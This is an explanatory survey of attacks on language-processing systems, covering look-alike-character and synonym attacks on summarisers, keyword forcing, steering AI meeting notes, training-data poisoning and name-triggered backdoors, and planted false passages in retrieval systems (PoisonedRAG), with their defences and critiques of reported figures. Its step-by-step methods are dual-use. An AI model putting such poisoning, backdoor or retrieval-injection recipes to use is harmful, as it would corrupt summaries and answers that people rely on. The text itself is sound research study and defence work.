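Computers store each character as a number, and characters with different numbers can look the same, such as the Latin H and the Cyrillic Н. These lookalikes are called homoglyphs. Other characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space, or reverse the order in which letters appear on screen. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, used such characters to attack language-processing models. A person sees a normal word, but the model may receive unfamiliar fragments or a marker for an unknown word. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) used the same technique to hide evidence from automatic fact-checking systems, and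 found that the search for effective changes often selected names and main verbs.

*Boosting Big Brother* (Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, 2023) adapted the attack to summarisers. The method first alters a whole news article, for example by replacing every letter with a look-alike. It then makes 20 copies, removes 250 of the alterations at random from each, and keeps the copy whose summary differs most from the original summary. It repeats this while the similarity between the two summaries is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. The aim is to ruin the summary with as few changes as possible, not to control its content. The search needs only the output of some summariser, and an attacker without access to one can leave the whole article altered.

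Boucher and colleagues removed the unusual characters from the output before comparing two summaries, because otherwise two words that look identical would count as different. The same precaution would have made the look-alike rows in the table above easier to interpret.

The choice of look-alike character matters more with newer models, because they often recognise a look-alike and write the ordinary character in its place. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that most popular LLMs can do this, but not for every character. To find characters that worked, the researchers asked the models about each candidate and kept those that people could read and the models couldn't. One was a variant of the numeral 7 that Gemini failed to identify.

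The natural defence is character normalisation, in which a program deletes invisible characters and converts look-alikes to their ordinary forms before the model reads the text. If the conversion table is complete, the model receives the original text and the attack has no effect, but in practice the tables have gaps. Boucher and colleagues found that Google's search index mostly neutralised two kinds of invisible character, but not the zero-width space, look-alikes or reversed text. They found no sign of such protection in Bing. A program also can't convert every Cyrillic letter to a Latin one without damaging genuine Russian text, so it would have to look for suspicious mixtures, such as one Cyrillic letter in an English word. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues offer an online detector for checking a single text by hand.

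### Synonyms

Normalisation does not protect against the replacement of one ordinary word with another. In *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) attacked summarisers by replacing words with near-synonyms. Their program finds the word that BART attends to most while writing the summary, excluding names of people and places. A language model proposes ten replacements that fit the sentence. The program then uses the gradient, as Wallace and colleagues did in their search for trigger phrases, to choose the one most likely to make the correct summary improbable.

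In one article, President Obama was asking voters to support his government's economic policies. Changing "government" to "party" led BART to generate a summary in which he "urges voters to back gop", meaning the Republicans. In the training data, "party" occurred alongside "gop" six times as often as "government" did, so the summary apparently reflected that association rather than who was speaking. Across 50 summaries made worse by such substitutions, the replacement words were on average four times rarer than the originals.

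Chen and colleagues lowered one summariser's ROUGE-1 score by 4.01 points by changing one word in short news items, and another's average ROUGE score by 7.33 by changing 5% of the text in longer articles. These losses are small compared with those that Thota and Nilizadeh report for a single letter, even though Chen and colleagues chose their words with access to the model's internals. The datasets differ, but the gap is another reason for caution about the larger figures. The replacements also slightly changed the meaning, so some of the loss may not be due to summariser error. Three doctoral students rated the sense of the altered articles at 4.0 to 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the originals.

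Chen and colleagues then trained BART on altered articles alongside the originals, with random typing errors added. During training, they also mixed alternative words into the model's internal representation of the summary, so that one odd word would be less likely to disrupt the words after it. The retrained model scored 38.15 on ROUGE-1 for attacked short items, against 35.23 for ordinary BART, and 42.17 against 36.45 for attacked long articles. Leaving out the altered articles lowered the score on short items to 36.71, a bigger drop than leaving out any other part of the method caused.

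The test attack was the one that had produced the training examples, as in Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh's project. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes to whole sentences or documents.

### Forcing words into a summary

An attacker may want a summary to contain particular content. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) forced chosen keywords into summaries of news sentences, although Boucher and colleagues later knew of no attacks on summarisers before their own. The *Seq2Sick* attack targeted small neural networks that wrote headlines, and it needs access to the network's internals.

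At each position *t* in the headline, the network gives every word *y* a score *z*ₜ(*y*) and, in the simplest case, writes the word with the highest score. For a keyword *k*, the attack tries to reduce

*L* = minₜ max(−ε, max_{*y*≠*k*} *z*ₜ(*y*) − *z*ₜ(*k*))

The difference at the end is how far the keyword's score is below the highest score of any other word. If "police" is 2 points behind at the first position and 0.5 behind at the third, *L* is 0.5, and the attack concentrates on the third. The attack succeeds when *L* falls below zero, and ε sets how large a lead is enough. With several keywords, the attack blocks any position where one keyword already has the highest score, so that the others are directed to different positions.

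The attack adds two penalties to *L*. The first penalises each source word it changes, and the second penalises altered vectors that drift away from those of real words. After each step, the attack replaces any altered vector with that of the nearest real word. A simpler version that made this replacement only at the end failed on all 100 sentences tested.

| Keywords | Success on Gigaword news sentences | Average number of words changed |
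|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 2.0 |
| 2 | 96.5% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 43.0% | 8.9 |

The sentences averaged 30 words, so changing five or nine words in one is easy to notice. In one example, the keywords were "police" and "arrest" and the source said that North Korea was entering its fourth winter of food shortages. The altered source read "north detectives is apprehended its fourth winter", and the headline became "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". The changes to the source are obvious, and the headline is a fair summary of the altered text, since detectives are police and "apprehended" means "arrested".

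Cheng and colleagues defend the changes on the grounds that a sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of the altered sentences. This is a weak test, because two sentences can be equally negative and report different events. The experiment shows that an attacker can control individual words of a summary, but not that the altered source still appears to say the same thing. The attack also worked less well on a transformer, the type of network behind today's LLMs, where its success rate with one keyword was 17% lower.

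### Speaking for the meeting notes

Meeting participants can steer an AI summary by how they speak, without altering anyone's text. Many companies use AI notetakers that transcribe a meeting and list its conclusions. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect some participants to start tailoring what they say to the notetaker as well as to their colleagues. A speaker might repeat short statements, speak early or when the topic changes, and use phrases that match the headings in the notes, such as "key takeaway" and "action item". Someone who wants to keep a budget problem out of the notes could say, "What matters here is the efficiency gains, not the temporary cost overrun."

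Everyone in the room hears such a remark and can object to it. It does harm later if people who weren't there treat the notes as an impartial record. The essay describes what may happen but doesn't measure how often a cue phrase gets a remark into the notes. Stéphane Bortzmeyer, commenting on the blog version, *AI Summarization Optimization* (Schneier and Evron, 2025), pointed out that even before AI, speakers kept their statements short and repeated them to help people remember. This makes it hard to distinguish manipulation from good speaking.

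Evron and Schneier suggest that notetakers could give less weight to repetition and cue phrases, label each point with its speaker, and take account of the speaker's role. Each change has a drawback. For example, a notetaker that gives less weight to the words "action item" will miss real ones, and one that favours senior staff will underreport what everyone else says. Labelling the speaker seems safest because it lets readers judge each point themselves.

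### Position bias in newer models

Speaking early helps only if current summarisers still give more weight to what comes first. Ma (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash does so in *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, using 120 news articles about abortion. The articles were grouped in threes, with one in favour of abortion rights, one neutral and one opposed. Gemini summarised each group in all six possible orders, with instructions to represent all sides fairly. Each article therefore appeared first, second and third twice each, which separates the effect of order from that of content.

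Ma found that summaries were closest to whichever article came first, as measured by BERTScore, which compares texts by the meaning of their words. Articles in first position scored between 0.021 and 0.038 higher than those in second or third, which did not differ reliably from each other. Position explained about 7% of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and about 4% for the opposed ones. It had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or on a measure of factual support. This bias is much smaller than the collapse that Thota and Nilizadeh found when they moved a document to the end. However, Ma measured overall resemblance to a whole article, and a summary can lose one important sentence without its score changing much.

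Placing text at the end of a source can also make it more likely to reach the summary. *ARC* (2025) traced the sentences of LLM summaries back to their sources and found that all the models drew more on the beginning and end than on the middle. The pattern was strongest in long legal cases, where the reference summaries did not show it. A remark in the middle of a long meeting may also be more likely to be left out.

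*Unstructured Evidence Attribution for Long Context Query Focused Summarization* (2025) found that LLMs also neglected evidence from the middle of their sources, and that training on shuffled documents could reduce this bias. However, shuffled training produced worse citations and evidence than ordinary training. Operators can also change the order of the inputs when they run the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) lists this among the lighter remedies in earlier research.

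In Thota and Nilizadeh's scenario, the fact-checker would be safer summarising the articles in several orders and checking every claim that appears in any of the summaries, although this takes more computation and produces more claims to check. A single random order would not be enough, because it would sometimes put the false story last, where the summariser is most likely to drop it. Look-alike characters could still make the claim unreadable in every order, so the fact-checker would need to normalise the text before summarising it.

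## Poisoned training data for a summariser

Normalising an article's characters and varying the order of articles do not protect against an attacker who gets bad examples into the summariser's training data, because this attacker can change the summaries without altering any article. Thota and Nilizadeh tried this in the same 2024 paper by poisoning the fine-tuning data of BART, T5 and Pegasus. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of one task, in this case articles paired with summaries. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so a few hundred altered summaries can make up a large share of one. An attacker can publish the altered dataset for developers to download.

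### Choosing which summaries to alter

Thota and Nilizadeh altered the training pairs that had the most effect on the model. They found them with influence functions, which estimate how a model's error on one example would change if another example counted for more in training. For a training pair *i* and a test pair *t*, the formula is

influence of *i* on *t* = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × ∇*L*(*i*)

Here *L* is the loss, which is high when the model gives the reference summary a low probability.

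- ∇*L*(*i*) is the gradient of the loss on the training pair. It contains one number for each of the model's parameters (the values that training adjusts), giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases.
- *H* is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the training loss curves. Multiplying by its inverse, *H*⁻¹, turns the gradient into a movement of the parameters. The sharper the curve, the less a given push moves them.
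- ∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ is the gradient on the test pair, written as a row. Multiplying by it turns the movement into a change in the loss on *t*.
- The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and *H* has 2 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by *H*⁻¹ then divides its first number by 2 and its second by 4. The gradient on the test pair is (1, 2).

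| Training pair | Gradient | After multiplying by *H*⁻¹ | Influence on *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | −(1 × 2 + 2 × 0) = −2 |
| B | (−2, −8) | (−1, −2) | −(1 × −1 + 2 × −2) = +5 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.1) | −(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.1) = −0.4 |

Giving A more weight would lower the loss on *t*, and giving B more weight would raise it. Changing C's weight would have little effect. B has the largest effect, ignoring direction. Influence is the rate at which the loss changes with a pair's weight. Each pair in a training set of 2,000 has a weight of 1/2,000, so deleting B would lower the loss on *t* by about 5/2,000, or 0.0025.

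A real model has too many parameters for this calculation. For a model with 400 million parameters, the Hessian would have 160 quadrillion entries. Thota and Nilizadeh therefore used DataInf, an approximation that avoids inverting the Hessian directly.

Their attack has four steps.

1. Fine-tune a model on 2,000 clean pairs, from either a news dataset or a set of scientific abstracts.
2. Score each training pair by its influence.
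3. Replace the summaries of the highest-scoring pairs and leave the articles as they are.
4. Fine-tune on the altered dataset.

For one version of step 3, GPT-3.5 reversed the sentiment of the summaries. One summary said that unemployment had dropped to 8.2%. The altered version said it had "increased to 8.2%", but still said that forecasters had expected 8.3%. For the other version, GPT-2 added abusive remarks to the summaries. The researchers chose this older model because it lacked the safeguards of its successors.

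The influence scores apply to the original summaries, and a pair's influence may change when its summary changes. The paper also reports no run with randomly chosen pairs, so it's unclear whether the ranking helped.

### How far the summaries changed

The researchers altered between 50 and 1,000 of the 2,000 pairs, or 2.5% to 50%. They compared the sentiment of each summary sentence with that of the matching sentence in the source. The paper gives exact figures only for transfer tests, in which the researchers used one model's influence scores to choose which pairs to alter, then trained a different model on the altered data. The table shows the lowest and highest percentage of inverted summaries in those tests.

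| Share of training data poisoned | Contrary summaries, news | Contrary summaries, science | Toxic summaries, news | Toxic summaries, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18–59 | 6–13 | 4–5 | 2–5 |
| 20% | 64–80 | 34–64 | 7–8 | 4–7 |
| 30% | 83–89 | 75–81 | 28–38 | 11–36 |
| 50% | 88–94 | 84–88 | 73–78 | 74–83 |

Contrary summaries inverted the sentiment of most news output once they made up a fifth of the training data. Toxic summaries inverted it less often, probably because the abuse came at the end of an otherwise unchanged summary. Thota and Nilizadeh report average toxicity scores of 0.5 to 0.7 out of 1 for models trained on at least 15% poisoned data. These scores are surprisingly close to the poisoned summaries' own average of 0.68, given that up to 85% of the training summaries were normal. The paper gives no toxicity score for an unpoisoned model.

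The figures for toxic poison also contain an unexplained pattern. Each set of poisoned pairs was used to train two other models. At 30% poison and above, the inversion rates of those two models differ by 2.17 to 2.24 points in all 18 comparisons. With 2,000 test documents, chance alone should make the differences vary more than that.

Inverting a summary's sentiment does not necessarily produce a believable falsehood. In one published example, a model trained with 10% poisoned data summarised a report on the theft of rare books from a London warehouse. The summary said that thieves "have not stolen" the books and did not cut holes in the roof, and that a dealer it quoted "does not tell Sky News" about his loss. A reader would see that something was wrong. A single reversed figure in an otherwise accurate summary would be more dangerous, but the 2024 attack didn't attempt this.

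The poisoned models also began to copy sentences from the source. Thota and Nilizadeh found the source sentence most similar to each summary sentence and averaged the similarities. BART's average rose once 7.5% of the training data was poisoned, and the averages for T5 and Pegasus rose at 10%. They did not expect this and leave the cause to future work. A model can hardly both copy sentences and invert them unless it makes small changes as it copies. The book summary looks like it was produced this way, with "not" inserted into one statement after another. Measures of sentence similarity often give a sentence and its negation a high score, so some of the apparent copying may be inversion.

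### Finding the poison and unlearning it

Two years later, in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) proposed a defence for developers who have the suspect dataset. It uses the attacker's influence calculations to find poisoned pairs. If poison has to pull a model away from what the clean examples teach it, poisoned pairs should have unusually high influence. The developer fine-tunes a model on the suspect data, calculates each pair's average influence on 1,000 clean validation documents, and flags the 20% of pairs with the largest values, positive or negative.

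Most pairs in that fifth are harmless, so automatic checks look for signs of four kinds of poison. Two are new in this paper, and GPT-5-mini wrote the poison for both.

| Poison | Change to the training summary | What the check flags |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary | Opposite sentiment | Positive source with negative summary, or the reverse |
| Toxic | Added abuse | A summary that a safety classifier considers unsafe |
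| False fact | One name, date, place or figure changed | A low score for agreement with the source |
| Bias | A demographic group's role or description changed | Negative descriptions attached to one group more than another |

The last stage is unlearning, which reduces the effect of the flagged pairs without training the model again from the beginning. Ordinary training subtracts the gradient from the parameters to lower the loss. Gradient-ascent unlearning adds it:

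θ(new) = θ(old) + α × Σ ∇*L*(*i*)

θ stands for the parameters, α sets the size of the step, and the sum runs over a batch of flagged pairs. Each step makes the poisoned summaries less probable, but it doesn't show the model what a good summary would be. Too many steps would damage the model's ordinary work. The method therefore takes small steps, at most 50 of them, and tests the model on clean articles after every ten. If ROUGE-1 falls below 95% of its original value, the developer goes back to the last saved version.

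Thota and Nilizadeh tested the defence on nine models, from T5-Small to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and six datasets of news, encyclopedia articles and scientific papers. They report that 85–92% of the flagged pairs were poisoned. On average, unlearning removed the effect of 85.3% of the poisoned pairs, while ROUGE-1 fell by 0.003 to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlearning also reversed most of the shift towards copying.

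The figures for recall, the share of the poison that the defence finds, are inconsistent with the paper's other figures. For BART with contrary summaries, 86% of the poisoned pairs were in the top fifth, yet the paper reports a recall of 93% after the content checks, which examine only that fifth. Recall exceeds the share of poison in the top fifth in all 36 combinations of model and attack. The authors may have calculated recall only for poison that had reached the top fifth. If so, the defence found 80% of all the poison at best (93% of 86%) and 60% at worst.

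Retraining may also be the better repair for small models. The paper compares unlearning with several alternatives at 10% poison.

| Repair | Poison effect removed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the flagged pairs and retrain | 100% | 18 min |
| Gradient-ascent unlearning | 85.3% | 14 min |
| Retrain only the affected parts of a model built in sections | 76.1% | 22 min |
| Remove the neurons most active on flagged pairs | 70.0% | 8 min |

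The first two methods both need the influence scores, which take another 14 minutes. Unlearning therefore saves four minutes out of 32 and leaves about 15% of the effect in place. It saves more time on the bigger language models, where unlearning takes about eight minutes and retraining several hours.

### An attacker who knows about the influence test

Poison that has little influence would escape the first stage of the defence. Thota and Nilizadeh tested this by spreading the poisoned pairs evenly over high, medium and low influence, and recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. This is still higher than expected, since the top fifth should then contain only about a fifth of the poison. The paper doesn't establish why. Recall may again cover only the pairs that reached the content checks, or replacing the summary of a low-influence pair may have made the pair influential, which would help the defence.

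Its figures for recovery under adaptive attack also conflict. The introduction says the defence still removed 78–82% of the effect. The results section gives 89.2% when the poison was spread over influence levels and 90.8% when the attacker mixed all four kinds, compared with 90.5% for the standard attack in the same test. Neither set of figures shows a large loss.

A more basic limitation is that the researchers who designed the defence also designed the attacks. Each content check looks for one of the four kinds of poison they planted. Another attacker might train a summariser to leave out any mention of a product recall. The altered summaries would be polite, accurate and unbiased, and probably pass all four checks.

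The main tests altered 5–20% of the training pairs, and some went up to 50%. An attacker who alters 20% of 30,000 pairs has to write 6,000 summaries, and a developer who read 20 pairs at random would see four of them on average. The results are little evidence of what an attacker could do by planting 50 in a dataset of that size.

### Testing a model without its training data

Developers often download a finished model and never see the data behind it. For this case, Thota and Nilizadeh measure how easily small changes to an article's opening, such as typing errors and look-alike characters, push the opening sentences out of the summary. They expected poisoning to make a model depend more heavily on the start of the text. Their score is

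sensitivity = (exclusion with changes − exclusion without changes) / exclusion without changes

If a model leaves out the opening of 10% of normal articles and 40% of altered ones, its sensitivity is (40 − 10)/10 = 3. Clean models averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Models trained on 10% poisoned data averaged 8.2 for contrary summaries and 8.7 for toxic ones. A threshold of 7.5 separated every poisoned model from every clean one. The poisoned models included some with mixed influence levels, which averaged 8.1.

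The results use a threshold of 7.5, but the method's stated rule is the clean average plus two standard deviations, which gives 6.0. About one clean model in 20 exceeds that level. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers chose 7.5 after seeing the scores, the perfect separation is partly a result of that choice.

The sensitivity score also has a ceiling, because a model can't exclude more than 100% of openings. To reach 7.5, a model must leave out the opening of fewer than 11.8% of normal articles. In the 2024 experiments, unpoisoned BART left out 12.6% of openings in the news sets, which would limit its score to 6.9. A poisoned model with the same exclusion rate on normal articles would pass the test even if every altered opening disappeared. Lower exclusion rates in the 2026 experiments could explain the higher scores, but the paper doesn't report those rates.

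### Summarisers that slant when a name appears

The poison in both of these studies affects summaries in general, so a developer who reads a sample of them has a good chance of noticing. A backdoor is harder to find, because the model behaves normally without its trigger. In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) built summarisers whose trigger was a name. If the name occurred in an article, the summary became more positive, more negative or more insulting. The attacker doesn't need to edit the article, since journalists will write the name anyway.

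Earlier backdoors made a model produce a fixed output, but a fixed sentence of praise would look odd in most summaries. An article has many acceptable summaries, so Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained the model to produce flattering ones. During training, a separate classifier scored the sentiment of each summary. The classifier takes words as input, but a summariser in training outputs a probability for each possible word, so they gave the classifier an average of the word vectors, weighted by those probabilities. If the summariser gives "struggled" a probability of 0.6 and "recovered" 0.4, the classifier receives 0.6 times the vector for "struggled" plus 0.4 times the vector for "recovered". Training can then use the classifier's error to adjust the summariser's probabilities.

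For a positive slant, the training minimises

α × *L*(*x*, *y*) + (1 − α) × *S*(*x*\*, positive) + (1/*c*) × [α × *L*(*x*\*, *y*\*) + (1 − α) × *S*(*x*, negative)]

*L* is the ordinary summarising loss and *S* is the classifier's loss. *x* is an article and *y* its reference summary, while *x*\* and *y*\* are the same texts with the trigger in place of another name. The first term keeps ordinary summaries accurate. The second makes summaries positive when the trigger is present, and the third keeps those summaries close to the reference. The fourth discourages a positive slant when the trigger is absent. With α at 0.9 and *c* at 4, for example, the four weights are 0.9, 0.1, 0.225 and 0.025.

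On BBC news articles, the classifier rated 41.2% of an ordinary BART model's summaries as positive. For the altered model, the share was 40.3% without the trigger and 65.3% with it, so the attack raised it by about 24 points over the ordinary model. ROUGE-1 fell by only 1.5 points with the trigger and rose slightly without it. For an article about Livingston, a Scottish town, an ordinary summary mentioned the town's last mining communities, while the slanted summary described "a strong sense of optimism about the future".

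The size of the effect varied with the trigger and the dataset. Using "Mozilla" as the trigger raised the share of positive summaries to 70.7%, but "David Attenborough" raised it only to 49.6%. On a collection from 38 news publishers, the gain was just 2.5 points. With patents, the fourth term overshot, and positive summaries without the trigger fell from 83.6% to 44.3%, which a developer could easily notice. Some articles are also too grim for any coherent summary to be positive.

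These results assume that the attacker trains the model. The slant was weaker when a victim did the final training.

| What the attacker supplies | Positive summaries when the name appears |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary model) | 41.2% |
| The finished summariser | 65.3% |
| Poisoned training data | 53.7% |
| A general language model that the victim turns into a summariser | 47.6% |
| A summariser that the victim fine-tunes on clean data | 44.8% |

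The poisoned data in the third row came from a slanted model, which summarised articles with the trigger inserted. The researchers kept the 79,960 summaries that were both positive and reasonably accurate. Added to the 204,045 original pairs, these made up 28% of the training set.

To find such a backdoor, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov insert a list of candidate names into test articles, one at a time, and measure how far each name moves the meaning of the summaries. If *d* is a name's average effect, *M* the median effect of all the names, and MAD the median distance from *M*, the test flags any name for which

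(*d* − *M*) / (1.4826 × MAD) > 2.24

If the median effect is 0.20 and the MAD is 0.02, a name with an effect of 0.35 scores 0.15/0.0297, or about 5, and the test flags the model as slanted. The defender can run the test without the training data and without knowing which way the slant goes.

The researchers tried this on three models with "Twitter" as the trigger, using a list of 40 company names that included it. The test found the right name in all three, although "Facebook" also scored high. It can't find a trigger that is missing from the list, such as a local politician or an unreleased product, and each name added to the list requires summarising the whole test set again. An attacker can train the model to change its summaries less, but this also weakens the slant.

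### How few documents are enough

The attacks described so far all altered a sizeable share of a fairly small dataset. In pre-training, the first stage of training, large language models learn from billions of words of web text, and an attacker can't hope to write several per cent of that. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the share matters at all. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

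Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the models to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable as ordinary language, and counted a rise of 50 as a working attack. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

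The number of poisoned documents also mattered more than their share when the trigger made a model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning when the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, even after the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned data.

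None of these behaviours involves giving a false answer. Gibberish is easy to learn and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it during pre-training. They leave open whether subtler behaviour needs more poisoned documents. They also didn't test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor.

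The fixed number may not apply to Thota and Nilizadeh's attack, which has no trigger. A backdoored model can learn one behaviour for inputs with the trigger and another for the rest, so clean examples don't contradict the poisoned ones. Without a trigger, clean and poisoned summaries teach the model opposite behaviours for the same kind of input, so the share of each should matter more. That would fit the steep rise in inverted summaries between 10% and 30% poison.

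Fine-tuning data remains the easier target, and careful attackers may get past the existing checks. In *CORDYCEPS*, Shao, Fleming and Baluta (2026) gained hidden control over models by poisoning 10% of the fine-tuning data. Poisoning only 1% kept about 90% of the effect, and the attack evaded the defences they tried. They measured control over the model, not whether its answers were true.

Medicine provides the most direct evidence on false information. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset. According to an account for physicians by the medical centre NYU Langone, corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. That is still about six times the share that 250 documents made up in the training data of Souly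 and colleagues' largest model. The result concerns medical text that models generate from what they have learned. The study doesn't show whether false training data would override a correct statement in the text a summariser is given.

An attacker who can edit a finished model doesn't need to poison any data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) reports planting false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The researchers tested the method on 1,025 facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks was preserved. Ordinary tests of medical ability would miss the change, and the developer would have no poisoned examples to find.

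Alber and colleagues propose checking the output instead, by comparing a model's medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. This works however the falsehood got into the model, but only for facts that someone has already recorded. The only record of this morning's news may be the article being summarised.

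## False documents planted in a question-answering system's collection

A false document can change a RAG system's answers as soon as the operator adds it to the search index, whereas poisoned training data has no effect until a model is trained on it. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted five short passages for each question they targeted, in collections of up to 8.8 million passages. In most of their tests, the system then gave their chosen false answer more than 90% of the time.

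Earlier researchers had mostly studied the retrieval of planted passages and their effect on the answer separately.

### Earlier attacks on open-domain question answering

In open-domain question answering, the system must find relevant passages before it can answer. In *Attacking Open-domain Question Answering by Injecting Misinformation*, Pan, Kan and colleagues (2021) built a collection of one million Wikipedia paragraphs, including the passages behind SQuAD's questions, and added false versions of some of those passages. Crowdworkers wrote some of these, for example by changing a statement that Tesla worked every day to "every day but Sunday". A language model produced the rest by blanking out names or phrases and filling the gaps with different ones.

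A keyword search fetched five passages for each question, and an extractive model marked the answer in them. The table gives the results for the best of the five models tested.

| False passages added | Number | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.3% |
| Written by crowdworkers | 2,023 | 58.2% |
| Names, dates and figures replaced by a model | 18,233 | 48.7% |
| Answers to the test questions replaced by a model | 10,101 | 29.5% |

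Knowing the questions helped an attacker more than altering more passages did. Replacing the answers to the test questions cut the score by more than half, while altering a larger number of passages without regard to the questions cut it by about a fifth.

False passages also mislead people. Pan and colleagues gave crowdworkers 500 questions, each with the true passage and three false versions of it. The workers answered 69.1% exactly right, compared with 86.6% when the other three passages were unrelated. The best model's score fell from 87.3% to 75.0%. A reader who has only the passages often can't tell which one is true, so planted false documents aren't adversarial examples in the AddSent sense, where a careful reader could see that the added sentence was about something else.

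Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, worked on retrieval. They looked for a passage *a* that the retriever would return for many different questions, by maximising its average score over *n* training questions:

(1/*n*) × Σ **q**(*x*ᵢ) · **d**(*a*)

When a retriever scores passages by dot product, a passage's average score across several questions equals its score against the average of the question vectors. Suppose two questions have the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (2, 2). A genuine passage at (3, 1) scores 10 on the first question and 6 on the second. A planted passage at (4, 4) scores 16 on both, so the retriever ranks it above the genuine one even if it answers neither question.

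Zhong and colleagues started from a random passage and used gradients to choose replacement words. To make several passages, they grouped questions with similar vectors and made one passage per group. They tested the passages on new questions from Natural Questions, a dataset whose answers are in Wikipedia. With Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled questions, a single passage of 50 tokens reached the top 20 for 84.2% of the questions. But with retrievers trained on labelled questions, a single passage reached the top 20 for at most 1% of questions, and at least one of 50 passages did so for between 19% and 81%.

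Passages made for one retriever almost never worked on another, and none worked on BM25, a standard keyword search. The passages were also nonsense and contained no answer. When Zou and colleagues tried such passages in a complete question-answering system, the passages took up 99% of the retrieved places for Natural Questions, but the system gave the attacker's answer to only 1% of the questions.

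### The two conditions

Zou and colleagues state two conditions that a planted passage has to meet.

- **Retrieval condition:** the passage must rank among the top *k* for the target question.
- **Generation condition:** the model must give the attacker's answer when this passage is the only one it reads.

A passage that meets the generation condition, meaning that it works when the model reads it alone, may still fail when the model also reads true passages. Zou and colleagues reason only that a passage that works alone is more likely to succeed alongside true ones.

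A planted passage must be retrieved for the target question and must also contain the false claim, and these two conditions can conflict. A copy of the question matches it very well but doesn't contain an answer. Zou and colleagues therefore build each passage from two parts, one that gets it retrieved and one that states the false claim.

1. **Write the claim.** GPT-4 writes about 30 words that support the false answer. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and the answer "Tim Cook", it wrote a short news item about Cook leaving Apple to run OpenAI.
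2. **Test it.** The attacker shows a model the text and the question. If the model doesn't give the false answer, GPT-4 writes another version. This took between 1.2 and 2.7 queries on average, depending on the dataset.
3. **Secure retrieval.** An attacker without access to the retriever puts the question itself in front of the claim. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters starts from the question and replaces words in it to raise the passage's score further, which takes about 26 seconds and leaves a string of broken words.

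The attacker repeats this five times for each question. GPT-4 varies its wording, so a filter for exact duplicates doesn't catch the five passages.

Zou and colleagues also planted each part separately. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of the five retrieved passages that were planted, and the second is the attack success rate. They used Contriever as the retriever and Google's PaLM 2 as the answering model.

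| Planted passage | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100 / 3 | 100 / 6 | 100 / 2 |
| Claim only | 48 / 69 | 99 / 100 | 36 / 57 |
| Question and claim | 96 / 97 | 100 / 99 | 89 / 91 |

For HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, the claim alone was enough. For the other two datasets, adding the question raised the success rate by 28 and 34 percentage points. The first row shows roughly how often the system produces the attacker's answer by accident.

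The researchers also planted instructions that told the model what to answer. These succeeded on only 62% of the Natural Questions targets, partly because fewer of them reached the top five. A false statement has another advantage for the attacker, because it contains no command for a filter to detect.

### Success rates

The main experiment used 100 target questions from each dataset and eight language models, from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna to GPT-4. GPT-4 also chose the false answers. The ranges in the table cover all eight models, but the figures for correct answers are for PaLM 2 only.

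| Dataset | Passages in the collection | Correct answers without an attack | Success without access to the retriever | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 70% | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 80% | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 83% | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Access to the retriever's parameters helped little, because planted passages that copied the question already made up most of the passages retrieved. The size of the collection also mattered little. Without that access, the attack succeeded on 94–100% of the same questions in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. A planted passage only has to outrank the passages that resemble the question, and a larger encyclopedia doesn't necessarily contain many more of those.

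In 1,000 tests with questions the researchers had not targeted, passages planted without access to the retriever were retrieved in 0.3% of cases and changed none of the answers. An operator who checked the system with general questions would see nothing wrong.

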